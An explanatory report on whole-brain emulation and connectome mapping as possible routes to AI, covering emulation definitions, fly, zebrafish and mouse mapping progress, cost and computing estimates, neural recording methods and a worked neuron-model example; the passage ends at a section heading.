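# Brain simulation and connectome mapping as routes to artificial intelligence

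## What does it mean to copy a brain, and how could that give AI?

Whole-brain emulation is a proposed technology for running a brain as software. Researchers would scan a brain finely enough to record its wiring, work out how its parts behave, and build a computer model that behaves like the original because it works the same way inside. A good enough copy of a human brain would have human abilities, so it would be a form of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most or all intellectual work. Less ambitious projects would instead study brain maps for principles or techniques that engineers can reuse.

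### Neurons, synapses and artificial networks

Neurons are the cells that carry signals through a brain. Jain and Lichtman (2026), in *From Pixels to Minds*, describe them as a relay from the senses to the muscles. Each neuron collects input through branching fibres called dendrites and sends its own signal along another fibre, the axon. In most neurons that signal is a spike, an electrical pulse of about a millisecond. Neurons pass signals to each other at synapses, and a single neuron may have thousands of partners, some of them far away. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons and trillions of synapses. The roundworm *C. elegans*, which neuroscientists have studied for decades because it is so small, has about 300 neurons.

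A connectome is a map of all the neurons in a nervous system and the synapses that join them. Jain and Lichtman call it a foundational blueprint but stress how much a purely anatomical map leaves out. Neurons use many chemical transmitters, each acting on a range of receptors. Ion channels, the pores that let charged particles through the cell membrane, determine how easily a neuron fires. Substances such as dopamine and serotonin can change how a whole circuit behaves while its wiring stays the same. A standard connectome shows very little of this.

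The artificial neural networks behind current AI share some terms with this biology but few of its mechanisms. A typical unit multiplies each input by a number called a weight, adds up the results and passes the sum through a simple function, with no spikes or chemistry. The physician Maximilian Schons, who led a large survey of brain emulation published in 2025, explains in *A Guide to Brain Emulation Models* that the weights start out random and an algorithm called backpropagation repeatedly adjusts them where the network's predictions don't match the data. The essay *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* compares scanning a brain to learning the weights of such a network. The comparison is useful but limited, because an engineer who has an artificial network's weights also knows exactly what each unit does with them, whereas someone with a connectome still has to find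 out what each neuron does with its inputs.

### Simulation and emulation

"Emulation" comes from computing, where an emulator is a program that reproduces the workings of another machine, as when a laptop runs games written for a handheld console. Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Whole Brain Emulation*, a roadmap that grew out of a workshop in Oxford, carried the word over to brains and gave it a formal sense. Suppose a system has an internal state x that changes according to a rule f, given some input I, and that a second rule g turns the state into an output O:

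x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)),  O(t) = g(x(t))

A model with its own state X and rules F and G simulates the system if, from a matching start and with the same inputs, it gives the same outputs within some tolerance. It emulates the system if F is also the same rule as f, up to a one-to-one relabelling of the states, so the match has to come from the internal dynamics and not just from a clever choice of G.

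Read strictly, this definition would rule out emulating a brain. Even three neurons can form a chaotic system, in which tiny initial differences grow until the model no longer matches the original. Sandberg and Bostrom therefore suggest a softer standard, under which the model's errors need only be smaller than the brain's own noise. An emulation could then diverge from the original, but only as much as the original itself might have changed course under slightly different noise.

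*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) adopts the same distinction and illustrates it with a language model trained on one person's diary. The model learns the statistical patterns of the text, so it can imitate the diarist's style and opinions convincingly. If asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, however, it will most likely invent something plausible. An emulation of the diarist's brain would retrieve the memory itself or report that there was none. A diary contains far too little information to determine the state of the brain that wrote it, so many different internal mechanisms could have produced the same pages.

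People use the term "brain simulation" more loosely than these definitions suggest. Schons's guide describes large language models as successful brain simulations, since they match human output. In another essay, *Building Brains on a Computer*, he says they are not brain simulators, because their architecture differs from the brain's. Neuroscientists nearly always use the term to mean a model of neural activity, which excludes chatbots.

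Any emulation is an emulation at some chosen level of detail, which makes it easy to claim the word for almost anything. Zanichelli and colleagues respond with a floor that they call a minimal brain emulation. Their web edition, *State of Brain Emulation 2025*, lists five conditions:

- The model covers approximately all of the brain's neurons.
- An accurate connectome, at the level of single synapses, constrains its connections.
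- It represents the diversity of cell types.
- Its units are at least point neurons, simplified model neurons that have no spatial shape, sum their inputs and fire past a threshold.
- It runs at the timescale of neuronal spiking.

The definition of "whole brain" is partly a convention. The full report sets the threshold at 90% of the neurons, and the web edition at 95% of the neurons across 95% of the brain's volume. The list also omits plasticity, the changes in synapses that underlie learning, so a model whose synapses never change could qualify. That is a serious gap for anyone who wants to create AI this way. Schons's own working definition of a "biologically faithful" emulation is much stricter. It adds the growth and pruning of connections, interacting chemical modulators, neurons with several electrical compartments and a virtual body.

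Zanichelli and colleagues say explicitly that meeting the five conditions does not show that a model is accurate. The conditions describe what goes into a model, while accuracy, or faithfulness, measures how closely its predictions match a living animal. A model can meet the conditions and still be inaccurate because a connectome determines only some of its parameters. Schons estimates that even one digital neuron with a few synapses has at least hundreds of adjustable parameters, including the strength of each synapse and the time the cell needs to recover after a spike. Modellers have to assume those values or fit them to recordings of neural activity, and recordings of an undisturbed brain are often compatible with many different settings. A model could contain every neuron and synapse of a fly and still respond wrongly to a smell because its inhibitory synapses were too weak. To detect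 such errors, researchers have to compare the model with recordings they did not use for fitting, with the animal's behaviour, and with the effects of switching particular neurons on or off.

The difference also matters in public debate. When viral posts described a demonstration by the company Eon Systems as a "fruit fly upload", the Carboncopies Foundation's *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded* objected that such claims bypass scientific checks, and called for careful definitions and agreed tests of success. The foundation promotes brain emulation and has no obvious motive to downplay it, yet it also holds that no validated working model of any brain exists, even for animals with a few hundred neurons.

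### Three ways from a brain to AI

Emulation is the most literal way to get AI from a brain. Sandberg and Bostrom describe increasing levels of success, starting with an inventory of parts and a complete scan. A higher level is a "species generic" emulation, with the full range of human behaviour and capacity to learn, and above that is an emulation recognisable as a particular individual. The highest level has three separate criteria: filling a human social role such as a job, having conscious experience, and being the same person as the original. A useful AI would need the general human capacities and perhaps the ability to do a job. It would not need to preserve anyone's identity, and whether it was conscious, though important for other reasons, would not settle whether it could do the work.

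Neuromorphic AI would borrow principles or algorithms from the brain without copying any particular brain. Its builders would study the brain until they understood the ones that make it intelligent, then write a system that uses them.

The loosest option is to borrow a single idea for an otherwise conventional machine-learning system. Schons compares this to chemists searching plants and animals for useful molecules. Brains have evolved over hundreds of millions of years to solve computational problems, and a fruit fly can walk, fly, smell and court using very little energy. Researchers could use an accurate brain model to find out how. How often neuroscience has supplied machine learning with ideas is contested.

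*The Technological Landscape Affecting Artificial General Intelligence* (Eth, 2017) compares emulation and neuromorphic AI with "de novo" AI, which programmers build from scratch. Eth focused mainly on safety, but the comparison is just as useful for understanding what each route requires.

| Route | What it takes from the brain | What its builders must understand | Main technologies, according to Eth |
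|---|---|---|---|
| AI from scratch | Nothing essential | Algorithms that yield intelligence | Computing hardware, AI research |
| Neuromorphic AI | Certain key features of its architecture | The concepts behind how brains process information | Computing hardware, neuroscience |
| Whole-brain emulation | The detailed structure of one particular brain | The details of how the parts work | More computing hardware, neuroscience, nanoscale probes |

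A machine-learning system that borrows one idea from the brain still belongs in the top row, because programmers design the rest of it. Other boundaries are also imprecise. Eth, for example, places a simulation of a generic human brain somewhere between neuromorphic AI and emulation.

Neuromorphic AI and emulation also differ in what happens when researchers don't understand part of the brain. Researchers building neuromorphic AI can write a different algorithm to do the same job, but an emulation that lacks a mechanism is an incomplete copy. Yet both routes draw on much of the same neuroscience. Sandberg and Bostrom listed neuromorphic engineering based on partial results as a benefit of working on emulation, and Eth worried that a push for emulation might produce neuromorphic AI first. So a programme to copy a brain could contribute to AI even if it never finishes the copy.

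### Why the parts might be enough

The case for emulation as a route to AI depends on avoiding a problem that other routes face, which is that nobody has a complete theory of intelligence. Sandberg and Bostrom argue that an emulator would need only a database of all the relevant low-level facts about a brain and the local rules by which each part changes from moment to moment. Running those rules on the database should produce the brain's large-scale behaviour, even if nobody understands it. They give the example of synchronised oscillations, which may help the brain bind features into a single percept. If these oscillations arise from the properties of neurons and their connections, a correct model of the neurons will oscillate too, even if its makers do not know what the oscillations are for.

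*Another Perspective on Massive Brain Simulations*, an article in Scientific American, describes a much less laborious version of the argument. Researchers would catalogue the types of neuron, model each type once and use that model wherever the type occurs, much as an engineer assumes that all resistors behave alike. Jain and Lichtman say the fruit fly may have more than a thousand types, so researchers would need a thousand or so models instead of roughly 140,000. This works only if neurons of the same type are similar enough to share a model without harming the simulation.

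Sandberg and Bostrom argue that researchers emulating a brain must know enough to recognise which data matter, and enough about the brain's overall behaviour to tell whether a model is working. They do not need a theory connecting the data to that behaviour. In 2008 Sandberg and Bostrom saw this as an advantage over AI research, which they thought had no clear measure of its distance from success. That contrast has weakened now that language models outperform people on many cognitive tasks, but their argument does not depend on it.

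Copying a brain to produce AI depends on several assumptions, which the roadmap lists. One is computability, meaning that a computer can calculate whatever the brain does, or at least everything that affects behaviour. The usual support for this is the physical Church–Turing thesis, the claim that a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, can compute every function that a physical process can. Even if the thesis is true, it implies only that a program exists, and that program might be hopelessly slow. Sandberg and Bostrom therefore separately assume that scientists can understand the smallest parts of the model well enough to simulate them, and that it is possible to build a computer that can run them all. They also assume that simulating the brain and some parts of the body is enough.

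The most important assumption is scale separation, which means that below some level of detail, only the combined effect of the parts matters. For example, physicists can predict how a laser's light grows and fades without following each atom, but they can't ignore the small eddies in a turbulent fluid, because these keep altering the large-scale flow. If the brain has scale separation, a model can replace everything below the cut-off with a summary. Sandberg and Bostrom accept that without it, whole-brain emulation is infeasible unless the model simulates the brain down to its smallest details.

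Stimulating a single neuron can sway an animal's decision about what it senses, so small disturbances do sometimes grow into differences in behaviour. But brains keep working despite noise at small scales, which is hard to explain if every molecular event matters. Every serious proposal already includes individual neurons, so it would take a similar result for individual molecules to threaten the argument that a simulation can leave out molecular detail.

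The 2008 roadmap lists eleven levels of detail for simulating a brain, from abstract information processing down to quantum physics. In an informal poll at the workshop, the consensus was that an emulation would need a level between 4 and 6. Level 4 models networks of spiking neurons, level 5 adds ion channels and membrane voltages, and level 6 adds the concentrations of transmitters and other small molecules. Two participants thought a coarser model might be enough, and two suspected that early emulations would need the states and positions of protein complexes. The point neurons of the 2025 minimum belong to level 4, the least detailed in the consensus range, which is another reason to treat that minimum as an entry requirement. Coarse models need less computing power but more understanding of what the brain is doing, while fine models rest on better-known physics but can need more computing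 power than any computer has.

Eth doubted that a scan of dead tissue combined with laboratory experiments on neurons could ever supply enough detail. He pointed out that computation goes on inside dendrites, axons and synapses, and that neurons influence one another through some 200 less common modulators and even through local electric fields. Cells can also behave differently in a dish than in a living brain. He concluded that emulation would probably require nanoscale probes, which nobody had yet built, to watch these processes in living tissue. His examples are good evidence that subcellular processes matter, but weaker evidence that anyone must measure them separately at every synapse. In *Randal A. Koene on Whole Brain Emulation* (2014), an interview with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Koene, who took part in the workshop, offered what he called a hunch. He suggested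 mapping structure at the scale of synapses throughout the brain, recording a great deal of electrical activity, and studying proteins closely only in representative samples. That would work if the samples are representative and a scan shows which sample each synapse resembles.

Nobody has settled by argument which details a faithful brain model needs, and Zanichelli and colleagues treat the question as strictly empirical. They propose to start with the worm, the larval zebrafish and the fruit fly, and to find out by collecting wiring, activity and molecular data from the same individual animals.

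## What would copying a human brain take, and how much of it exists?

Researchers have mapped the complete wiring of several worms and fruit flies, recorded activity in most of a young zebrafish's brain at about one frame a second, and run very simplified simulations at close to human scale. The largest synapse-level map of human brain tissue covers about one cubic millimetre. This is still far from a copy of a human brain, and the 2008 roadmap describes what making one would involve.

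### The 2008 roadmap

Sandberg and Bostrom divided the job into scanning a brain, translating the scan into a software model, and simulating that model. They expected the first scans to destroy the brain, because technicians would preserve the tissue chemically, cut it into very thin sections and photograph each one. The thinnest axons, and the stalks that connect many synapses to their dendrites, can be 50 nanometres (billionths of a metre) across or less. The workshop participants therefore settled on a resolution of 5 × 5 × 50 nanometres. At that resolution, a human brain contains about 1.1 × 10²¹ voxels, or three-dimensional pixels.

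The roadmap tentatively estimates how long slicing and imaging a brain would take. A thousand cutting machines, each ten times faster than those of 2008, would need 3.5 years to slice one brain. A thousand electron microscopes, each with a thousand beams reading a million voxels a second, would together read 10¹² voxels a second. They would finish in under four years if only a tenth of the tissue needed full resolution. Sandberg and Bostrom thought a thousand-beam microscope might be achievable within a decade.

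For translation, software would line up the images, fill in damaged areas, trace every neuron, find the synapses and sort the cells into types. It would also have to estimate how each part behaves, which is much harder. Electron microscope images give some clues. Synapses with a thick band of material on the receiving side mostly excite the next neuron, and those with a thin band seem to inhibit it. Sandberg and Bostrom considered it a major unresolved issue whether images could also reveal a synapse's strength or its chemical transmitter. When they wrote, people traced cell membranes by hand at one to two hours per cubic micrometre, so a cubic millimetre would have taken at least a billion hours.

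The last stage needs enough memory to hold the model, enough processing power to run it and enough bandwidth to move signals between processors. It also needs a simulated body and surroundings, but Sandberg and Bostrom expected these to add very little to the computing required. The requirements for the brain itself depend on the level of detail. Their estimates for a human brain running in real time are below, with speed in FLOP (single arithmetic operations) per second.

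| Level | What the model tracks | Storage (terabytes) | Speed (FLOP per second) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Average activity of groups of neurons | 50 | 10¹⁵ |
| 4 | Individual spiking neurons and their synapses | 8,000 | 10¹⁸ |
| 5 | Also ion channels and voltages in each part of a cell | 10,000 | 10²² |
| 6 | Also concentrations of transmitters and other small molecules | 10⁶ | 10²⁵ |
| 7 | Also proteins and gene expression | 10⁷ | 10²⁶ |
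| 8 | Also the states of protein complexes | 10⁸ | 10²⁷ |
| 9 | Also where those complexes are in the cell | 10⁹ | 10³⁰ |
| 10 | Single molecules | 3.1 × 10¹⁴ | 10⁴³ |

The figures come from simple multiplication. At level 4 the model has 10¹⁵ connections at 8 bytes each, which makes 8,000 terabytes. Each connection also needs about 10 operations per time step, at a thousand steps per second, which makes 10¹⁹ operations a second, ten times the figure in the roadmap. Sandberg and Bostrom call their estimates "quite debatable" and claim only order-of-magnitude accuracy. Level 5 divides each neuron into about 10,000 compartments and updates them ten times as often. Storage barely changes, but the processing requirement rises by a factor of 10,000. Computing power requirements differ ten-millionfold across levels 4 to 6, the workshop's consensus range for the level needed.

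Sandberg and Bostrom planned to settle that question on small systems first. Once a pipeline could turn a tissue sample into a running model without much human help, researchers would scale it up from worms and insects to mice, larger mammals and finally people. They guessed that computing power and funding for scanning facilities would be the main limits on large simulations. In 2008 they saw no obstacle to attempting an invertebrate simulation right away, although nobody yet had a wiring map of an insect brain.

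### How to map a brain

Most connectomes still come from the kind of process the roadmap describes. Zanichelli and colleagues explain that researchers fix a brain chemically, cut it into sections often only tens of nanometres thick, and image them with an electron microscope, which can show single synapses. Software aligns the images and traces each neuron from one section to the next. People then proofread the result, looking mainly for places where the software has split one neuron in two or joined two together. These mistakes matter because an axon can run a long way and contact many cells, so a single false join can give one neuron many of another's partners.

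Automated tracing is the biggest change since 2008. For the whole adult fly brain imaged in 2018, tracing a neuron took an average of 11.2 hours of human work. By 2021 the FlyWire project, in which people corrected an automated tracing, had cut this to 19 minutes. Zanichelli and colleagues report that the latest AI methods have reduced key error rates by another factor of ten or more. They think this lowers the cost of proofreading to about that of imaging, which would make it affordable to reconstruct a cubic millimetre of mammalian brain in full. They still call proofreading an important bottleneck, especially for mammals, whose neurons are large and have complicated shapes.

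Electron microscopy images also reveal very little about molecules such as receptors and ion channels, and better tracing does not fix this.

Expansion microscopy could help with both problems. Researchers embed the tissue in a gel that swells and pulls its contents apart evenly, so an ordinary light microscope can resolve details normally too small for it. Molecular labels survive the process, and different colours can mark different proteins. Some versions expand fly tissue more than fortyfold. In mouse cortex, researchers have reached a resolution of about 20 nanometres, fine enough to trace densely packed neurons. Other teams have imaged whole mouse brains far faster than an electron microscope could, but at lower resolution. As of September 2025, nobody had combined that resolution with that speed in a whole mammalian brain.

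Expansion microscopy also makes protein barcodes possible. Researchers alter an animal's genes so that each neuron makes its own combination of marker proteins. If a tracing breaks off at a damaged section, software can look for the same combination on the other side and reconnect the pieces without human help. In flies, a system called Bitbow uses five fluorescent proteins, each able to appear in three parts of the cell. That gives 15 markers that can be on or off, and 2¹⁵ − 1 = 32,767 combinations with at least one marker on. A fly has several times that many neurons, so some have to share a barcode. Sharing is often harmless, since software only has to distinguish the neurons near a break. A unique barcode for each of 86 billion human neurons would take at least 37 markers, and more if barcodes are assigned at random. Getting the markers into a human brain is also a problem, since they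 have to be there before death.

X-ray microscopy is a less mature alternative that can image much thicker pieces of tissue, so it requires fewer cuts and leaves fewer sections to line up. Zanichelli and colleagues report resolutions below 40 nanometres, which is fine enough to see individual synapses, but only under specialised laboratory conditions.

### The maps so far

The first connectome, of the worm *C. elegans*, took 15 years. John White and his colleagues traced neurons with coloured pens on printed micrographs because their computer, which had 64 kilobytes of memory, was not powerful enough. They pieced the map together from several animals and published it in 1986. Researchers have since produced about ten datasets from individual worms. Although the worm is famous for its uniform nervous system, as many as 40 to 50% of the synaptic connections can differ between two worms of the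 same age and sex, so one map does not fully represent the species.

The first complete map of an insect's brain came much later. It covered a fly larva's 3,016 neurons and 548,000 synapses. In Live Science's *1st complete map of an insect's brain contains 3,016 neurons*, two outside neuroscientists described it as the first to trace every synaptic pathway in an insect's central brain. A partial map of an adult fly's brain had already covered 25,000 neurons and 20 million synapses in 2020. In 2024, the FlyWire project published a map of a whole adult female fly brain, with about 140,000 neurons and over 50 million synapses, after 33 person-years of proofreading.

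Those maps left out the ventral nerve cord, the fly's equivalent of a spinal cord, or covered it in a different animal, which makes it hard to follow a signal from the brain to the legs. Two recent maps each cover the brain and nerve cord of a single fly. In June 2026 a team led by laboratories at Harvard Medical School and Princeton published the wiring of an adult fly's entire central nervous system, as reported in AZoLifeSciences' *New Open Access Connectome Unveils Intricate Fruit Fly Neural Connections* (2026). The map contains about 160,000 neurons, according to Finch's *Scientists mapped a fruit fly's 160,000 neurons*. A preprint with a fully proofread map of a male fly's central nervous system had been public since October 2025, although the announcement of the 2026 map called it a first.

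Berg, Beckett and colleagues (2026) published that male map in *Cell* on 3 September 2026, in a paper titled *Sexual dimorphism in the complete Drosophila male central nervous system connectome*. Google Research's *A connectomics milestone mapping the complete male fruit fly brain* describes it as the largest brain map to date by number of neurons and says it came from a ten-year partnership. According to UKRI's *World-first map of a male fly brain a win for neuroscience*, the team cut a nervous system the size of a poppy seed into 66 pieces, then repeatedly scanned the surface of each piece and shaved off a thin layer. The map contains 124 million synaptic connections. MRC Laboratory of Molecular Biology's *First complete connectome of male fly central nervous system* reports that it has 166,700 neurons and took the equivalent of 44 years of human labour.

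That is about half an hour of work per neuron, assuming a 2,000-hour working year. FlyWire's 33 person-years for 140,000 neurons works out to nearly the same. The comparison is rough because the two projects may have counted different tasks, but it gives no sign that finished fly maps took less work per neuron in 2026 than in 2024, or that the newest AI methods saved labor.

The male map also suggests that modelling each type of neuron only once may save much less work than it first seemed to. The MRC laboratory counts 11,710 types in the male nervous system, with an average of only about 14 neurons per type, whereas this shortcut had seemed to need a thousand or so models. But many of these types may differ only in shape and wiring and behave alike electrically, in which case far fewer models would be enough.

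The larval zebrafish should be next. Its brain has about 100,000 neurons, fewer than a fly's, but it is a vertebrate brain. Several teams have imaged one at synaptic resolution. As of September 2025, software had finished tracing the best-known dataset, but people were still proofreading it. Zanichelli and colleagues give estimates of the time remaining, from a year or two to "a few years".

The largest dense reconstruction of mouse brain tissue is a cubic millimetre of visual cortex mapped by the MICrONS consortium. It has around 120,000 neurons and 523 million synapses, more than four times as many synapses as the whole male fly map. It covers about 0.2% of the mouse brain, and people have proofread only a small fraction of its neurons. Current projects aim for 10 cubic millimetres, or 2 to 3% of the mouse brain. The human sample, from the temporal cortex, is about 0.00007% of a brain and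 contains about 16,000 identified cells. As of September 2025, people had fully proofread 104 of them.

### What a map would cost

Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that the original worm map cost about $16,500 per neuron in 2025 dollars, including every step from preparing the tissue to proofreading. They put the figure for recent larval zebrafish projects at roughly $100, a 165-fold fall in about four decades. The $100 figure is tentative because those projects hadn't finished proofreading.

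At $100 a neuron, mapping a mouse brain of 70 million neurons would cost $7 billion, which is very expensive for a science project. Mapping a human brain of 86 billion neurons would cost $8.6 trillion, more than any government spends in a year. To map a mouse brain for $1 billion, researchers would have to cut the cost to about $14 a neuron, a sevenfold reduction. To map a human brain for $100 billion, they would have to cut it to about $1.20 a neuron, roughly 86 times less than the cost for the zebrafish. The cost per neuron has fallen by a larger factor since 1986, so a reduction of this size is conceivable.

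But the price per neuron understates the cost for mammals, whose brains have more tissue to slice and image for each neuron. A larval zebrafish has 100,000 neurons in about 0.08 cubic millimetres, while a mouse has 70 million in roughly 450. That is about eight times as much tissue per neuron, and the figure for humans is about seventeen times. If cost scaled with volume instead of neuron count, the zebrafish price would be $125 million per cubic millimetre, which comes to about $56 billion for a mouse and $150 trillion for a human. The true cost is probably lower, since large projects spread their fixed costs and automated tracing keeps improving. Still, the calculation suggests that $7 billion for a mouse is optimistic at today's prices.

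Proofreading the male fly's 166,700 neurons took 44 working years. At that rate, a mouse brain would take around 18,000 working years and a human brain about 23 million. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people in the world work directly on brain emulation. A human map is therefore infeasible unless proofreading is almost entirely automated.

The images would also need to be stored. At 10 nanometres in each direction, Zanichelli and colleagues estimate about one exabyte (a million terabytes) for a mouse brain and 2 to 2.8 zettabytes (a zettabyte is a thousand exabytes) for a human one. Their web edition halves both figures, probably because it assumes one byte per voxel instead of two. AI-based compression has shrunk some datasets by a factor of up to 128, which would bring the human scan down to around 20 exabytes. Sandberg and Bostrom suggested tracing each batch of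 images as it arrived and then deleting it. They also recognised that nobody could then go back and check a doubtful synapse, a serious drawback when scans are expensive and a particular human brain is irreplaceable.

### Recording a living brain

In 2008 Sandberg and Bostrom suggested inferring a neuron's behaviour from the scan, if possible. Zanichelli and colleagues instead treat recording living brains as a separate core capability, alongside mapping and modelling. Modellers need the recordings to fit and test the values that a wiring map does not provide.

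An ideal recording would capture every spike of every neuron while the animal behaved naturally. Zanichelli and colleagues set the threshold at more than 90% of an animal's neurons recorded at once, with single spikes visible. No one has reached it in any organism.

Each available recording method has a different limitation. Electrodes can time spikes to the millisecond, but the best probes pick up only hundreds to a few thousand neurons, all close to the probe. Calcium imaging covers many more. Researchers engineer an animal so that its neurons make a protein that glows when calcium flows in, as it does when a neuron fires, and then film the glow through a microscope. The glow rises and fades much more slowly than a spike, and a microscope takes time to scan a whole volume, so bursts of spikes blur together. Voltage imaging, which uses proteins that respond directly to a neuron's voltage,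 is fast enough to show single spikes, but its weak signal limits how many neurons researchers can film and for how long.

Some of the best results in Zanichelli and colleagues' survey show the compromises:

| Animal and method | Coverage | Frames per second |
|---|---|---|
| Worm, calcium, moving freely | About 150 neurons, half the total | 1.7 |
| Larval zebrafish, calcium | 70,000–80,000 neurons, 70–80% | About 1 |
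| Larval zebrafish, voltage | 25,000–33,000 neurons, 25–33% | Over 200 |
| Fruit fly, calcium | Whole brain by volume, without separating all the cells | 28 |
| Mouse, calcium | Up to 1 million neurons, about 1% | 2 |
| Mouse, voltage | Over 300 neurons | 400 |

Zanichelli and colleagues combine coverage and speed by multiplying the number of neurons by the frame rate, capped at 200 frames a second. By this measure, a complete recording of a larval zebrafish brain would yield 20 million measurements a second. The calcium recordings, which look nearly complete by neuron count alone, capture about 0.4% of that. The voltage recording captures a quarter to a third, by far the closest to a full record of any brain, but the technique is new and the data came from a single fish. A complete recording of a mouse brain would yield 14 billion measurements a second, and the million-neuron recording captures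 about 0.014% of that. The capacity of neural recordings, by the same measure, has still grown about a hundredfold since 2008.

Each animal also has its own difficulties. The worm bends as it crawls, so software has to keep track of which glowing dot is which neuron. The larval zebrafish is transparent, but it can see the light used in the fastest microscopes, which can interfere with experiments on vision. Infrared light avoids that problem, but imaging with it is slower and poses some danger to the fish, because its eyes absorb the light. Flies breathe through air-filled tubes that run into the brain and scatter light. The team that filmed a whole fly brain at 28 frames a second had to remove some of these tubes surgically. Each voxel in its images was also about 10 micrometres deep, while the fly's cell bodies are mostly 2 to 6 micrometres across.

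For mammals, Zanichelli and colleagues expect severe physical limits on recording brain activity to persist for the foreseeable future. Mapping has a great advantage because preserved tissue doesn't move or die, and researchers can spend years imaging it. To record activity, they must work with a living animal, through tissue that scatters light, and usually with the animal's head held still. Most recordings last minutes or hours, a hundredth to a thousandth of a lifetime at best. Chemical signals are even harder to record. The zebrafish brain has more than 100 known neuropeptides, small proteins that neurons use as signals, and researchers still lack sensors for most of them.

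This leaves very few animals with both a recording and a map. MICrONS recorded about 75,000 neurons in a mouse over 14 sessions before slicing the same piece of cortex. Another team filmed over 70,000 neurons in a zebrafish for two hours and then imaged that fish's brain for a connectome, which was still unfinished in September 2025. With both, researchers can check whether features visible in the map, such as synapse size, predict how a neuron behaves. If so, modellers could use a map to estimate how neurons behave in a human brain, which no one could ever record in full. Otherwise, they would have to guess much of the model even with a perfect human connectome.

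### Running the model

Computing power has changed the most since 2008, largely because of commercial demand unrelated to neuroscience, as Sandberg and Bostrom expected. A single graphics processing unit (GPU), the type of chip used to train most AI systems, can now simulate an entire insect nervous system.

Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that simulating a mouse brain with simple neurons, either point neurons or neurons with five compartments, would take 15 to 30 kilobytes of memory and 0.3 to 4 million operations a second for each neuron. The whole brain would need 1 to 2 terabytes and about 10¹⁴ operations a second. A single high-end GPU can calculate that fast, but in 2025 the GPU with the most memory had only 288 gigabytes, so the model would need at least four to seven GPUs. In the web edition, they give the same memory estimate but 50 to 100 times more processing, so the processing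 estimate is much less settled than the memory estimate.

For a human brain, the web edition estimates 1 to 3 petabytes of memory (a petabyte is 1,000 terabytes) and about 10¹⁹ operations a second. That is close to what the roadmap's level 4 requires. Holding the model alone would take roughly 3,500 to 10,000 of the same GPUs. Clusters of that size exist, so a lack of hardware no longer prevents a human-scale simulation with simple neurons.

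The difficulty is moving data. A level 4 model does only about 10 operations on the 8 bytes that describe each synapse before it needs the next 8. A modern GPU can do the arithmetic much faster than its memory can deliver the data. Splitting the model over thousands of chips adds a second delay, because each neuron may have thousands of partners, many of them on other chips, and a real-time simulation has to deliver every spike within about a millisecond. Zanichelli and colleagues therefore name memory capacity and interconnect, the links between chips, as the main hardware limits at mammalian scale, ahead of raw processing power. They don't estimate how much interconnect a simulation would need, partly because it depends on the wiring of brains nobody has mapped.

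Programmers have long worked around these limits. One simulation described in the roadmap ran 8 million simple neurons on 4,096 processors at a tenth of real speed, partly by bundling all the spikes sent between two processors into a single message. In 2005 Eugene Izhikevich simulated a network of human scale, with 10¹¹ neurons and 10¹⁵ synapses, on 27 processors. He didn't have enough memory to store the connections, so his program regenerated them as needed. Simulating one second of activity took 50 days. Sandberg and Bostrom pointed out that this doesn't work for emulation, because an emulation has to store the connections of a particular brain.

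More recent simulations on large GPU clusters have approached human scale with much better hardware. Zanichelli and colleagues class them as feasibility studies, which seems right. The simulations show that a computer can handle that many units, but the units are simplified, and models in general still mostly leave out neuromodulators such as dopamine. The simulations also can't use a human brain's real wiring, since nobody has mapped it. Such a simulation could run perfectly and still share only the number of neurons and some overall statistics with any person's brain.

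The conclusion that memory matters more than speed also depends on using simple model neurons. If a faithful copy needs level 5 detail, the roadmap's estimate is 10,000 terabytes of memory and 10²² operations a second. About 35,000 of those GPUs could hold the model, but each would have to perform nearly 3 × 10¹⁷ operations a second, which is more than any current chip can do. Speed would then be the bottleneck, as Sandberg and Bostrom expected.

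## Does a wiring diagram give a working brain?

So far, models built from wiring diagrams reproduce only part of what a brain does. Starting from the fruit fly's connectome, researchers have correctly predicted which neurons take part in a few reflexes and how its motion-detecting cells respond. No connectome-based model yet reproduces its animal's full range of behavior, even for the roundworm, whose wiring has been public for forty years. Most of the difficulty comes from values that a wiring map doesn't include.

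### What the map leaves out

*Are flies playing Beat Saber?* (Mineault, 2026) represents a connectome as a large matrix in which the entry Aᵢⱼ counts the synapses from neuron j to neuron i. The count is only a rough guide to the strength of a connection, because one synapse can pass more current than another. It also doesn't show how long a signal takes to arrive or how easily the receiving neuron fires.

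Modellers also need to know whether each connection excites or inhibits its target. For the fly, software predicts the transmitter at each synapse from electron microscope images. Even a correct prediction may not show whether the connection is excitatory or inhibitory, since glutamate excites some fly neurons and inhibits others.

A connectome can miss signals that don't pass through chemical synapses. Gap junctions are pores that let current flow directly between two neurons without a transmitter, and researchers can't identify them in the images used to make the FlyWire map. Neuropeptides can drift to neurons that aren't connected to the one that released them. A connectome also records the synapses an animal had when it died, but not the rules by which experience would have changed them, so a model built from the map alone has no way to learn.

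Modellers can assume the missing values or fit them to recordings. They can also set them by training the model, as engineers train an artificial network, until it performs a task they believe the real circuit performs.

### One neuron, one step

Many connectome-based models use the leaky integrate-and-fire neuron, a point neuron whose voltage leaks back towards rest when its input stops. Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, use two equations for each neuron:

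dv/dt = (g − (v − V_rest)) / T

dg/dt = −g / τ

Here v is the neuron's voltage and g is the lingering effect of recent input. The resting voltage V_rest is −52 millivolts (mV), and the threshold is −45 mV. The constant T sets how fast the voltage fades and is 20 milliseconds, while τ sets how fast g fades and is 5 milliseconds. If a partner fires, g changes 1.8 milliseconds later by 0.275 mV for each synapse between the two neurons, rising if the partner is excitatory and falling if it is inhibitory. A neuron that reaches the threshold sends a spike, returns to −52 mV and stays there for 2.2 milliseconds.

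Suppose a neuron is at rest when an excitatory partner with 40 synapses onto it fires. The resting neuron's g jumps to 40 × 0.275 = 11 mV. Over the next millisecond, its voltage rises by about (11 − 0) / 20 = 0.55 mV, to −51.45 mV, while g falls by 11 / 5 = 2.2 mV, to 8.8 mV. In the millisecond after that, the voltage rises by another (8.8 − 0.55) / 20, or about 0.41 mV. Solved exactly, the equations give a peak of 1.7 mV above rest after about 9 milliseconds, which is less than the 7 mV rise the neuron needs to fire.

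Four such partners firing together would raise the voltage by 6.93 mV, just too little to make the neuron fire. If every synapse were 2% stronger, it would fire. A small error in a value that nobody has measured can therefore determine whether a signal passes, although many such errors may average out in a large network.

### Forty years of the worm

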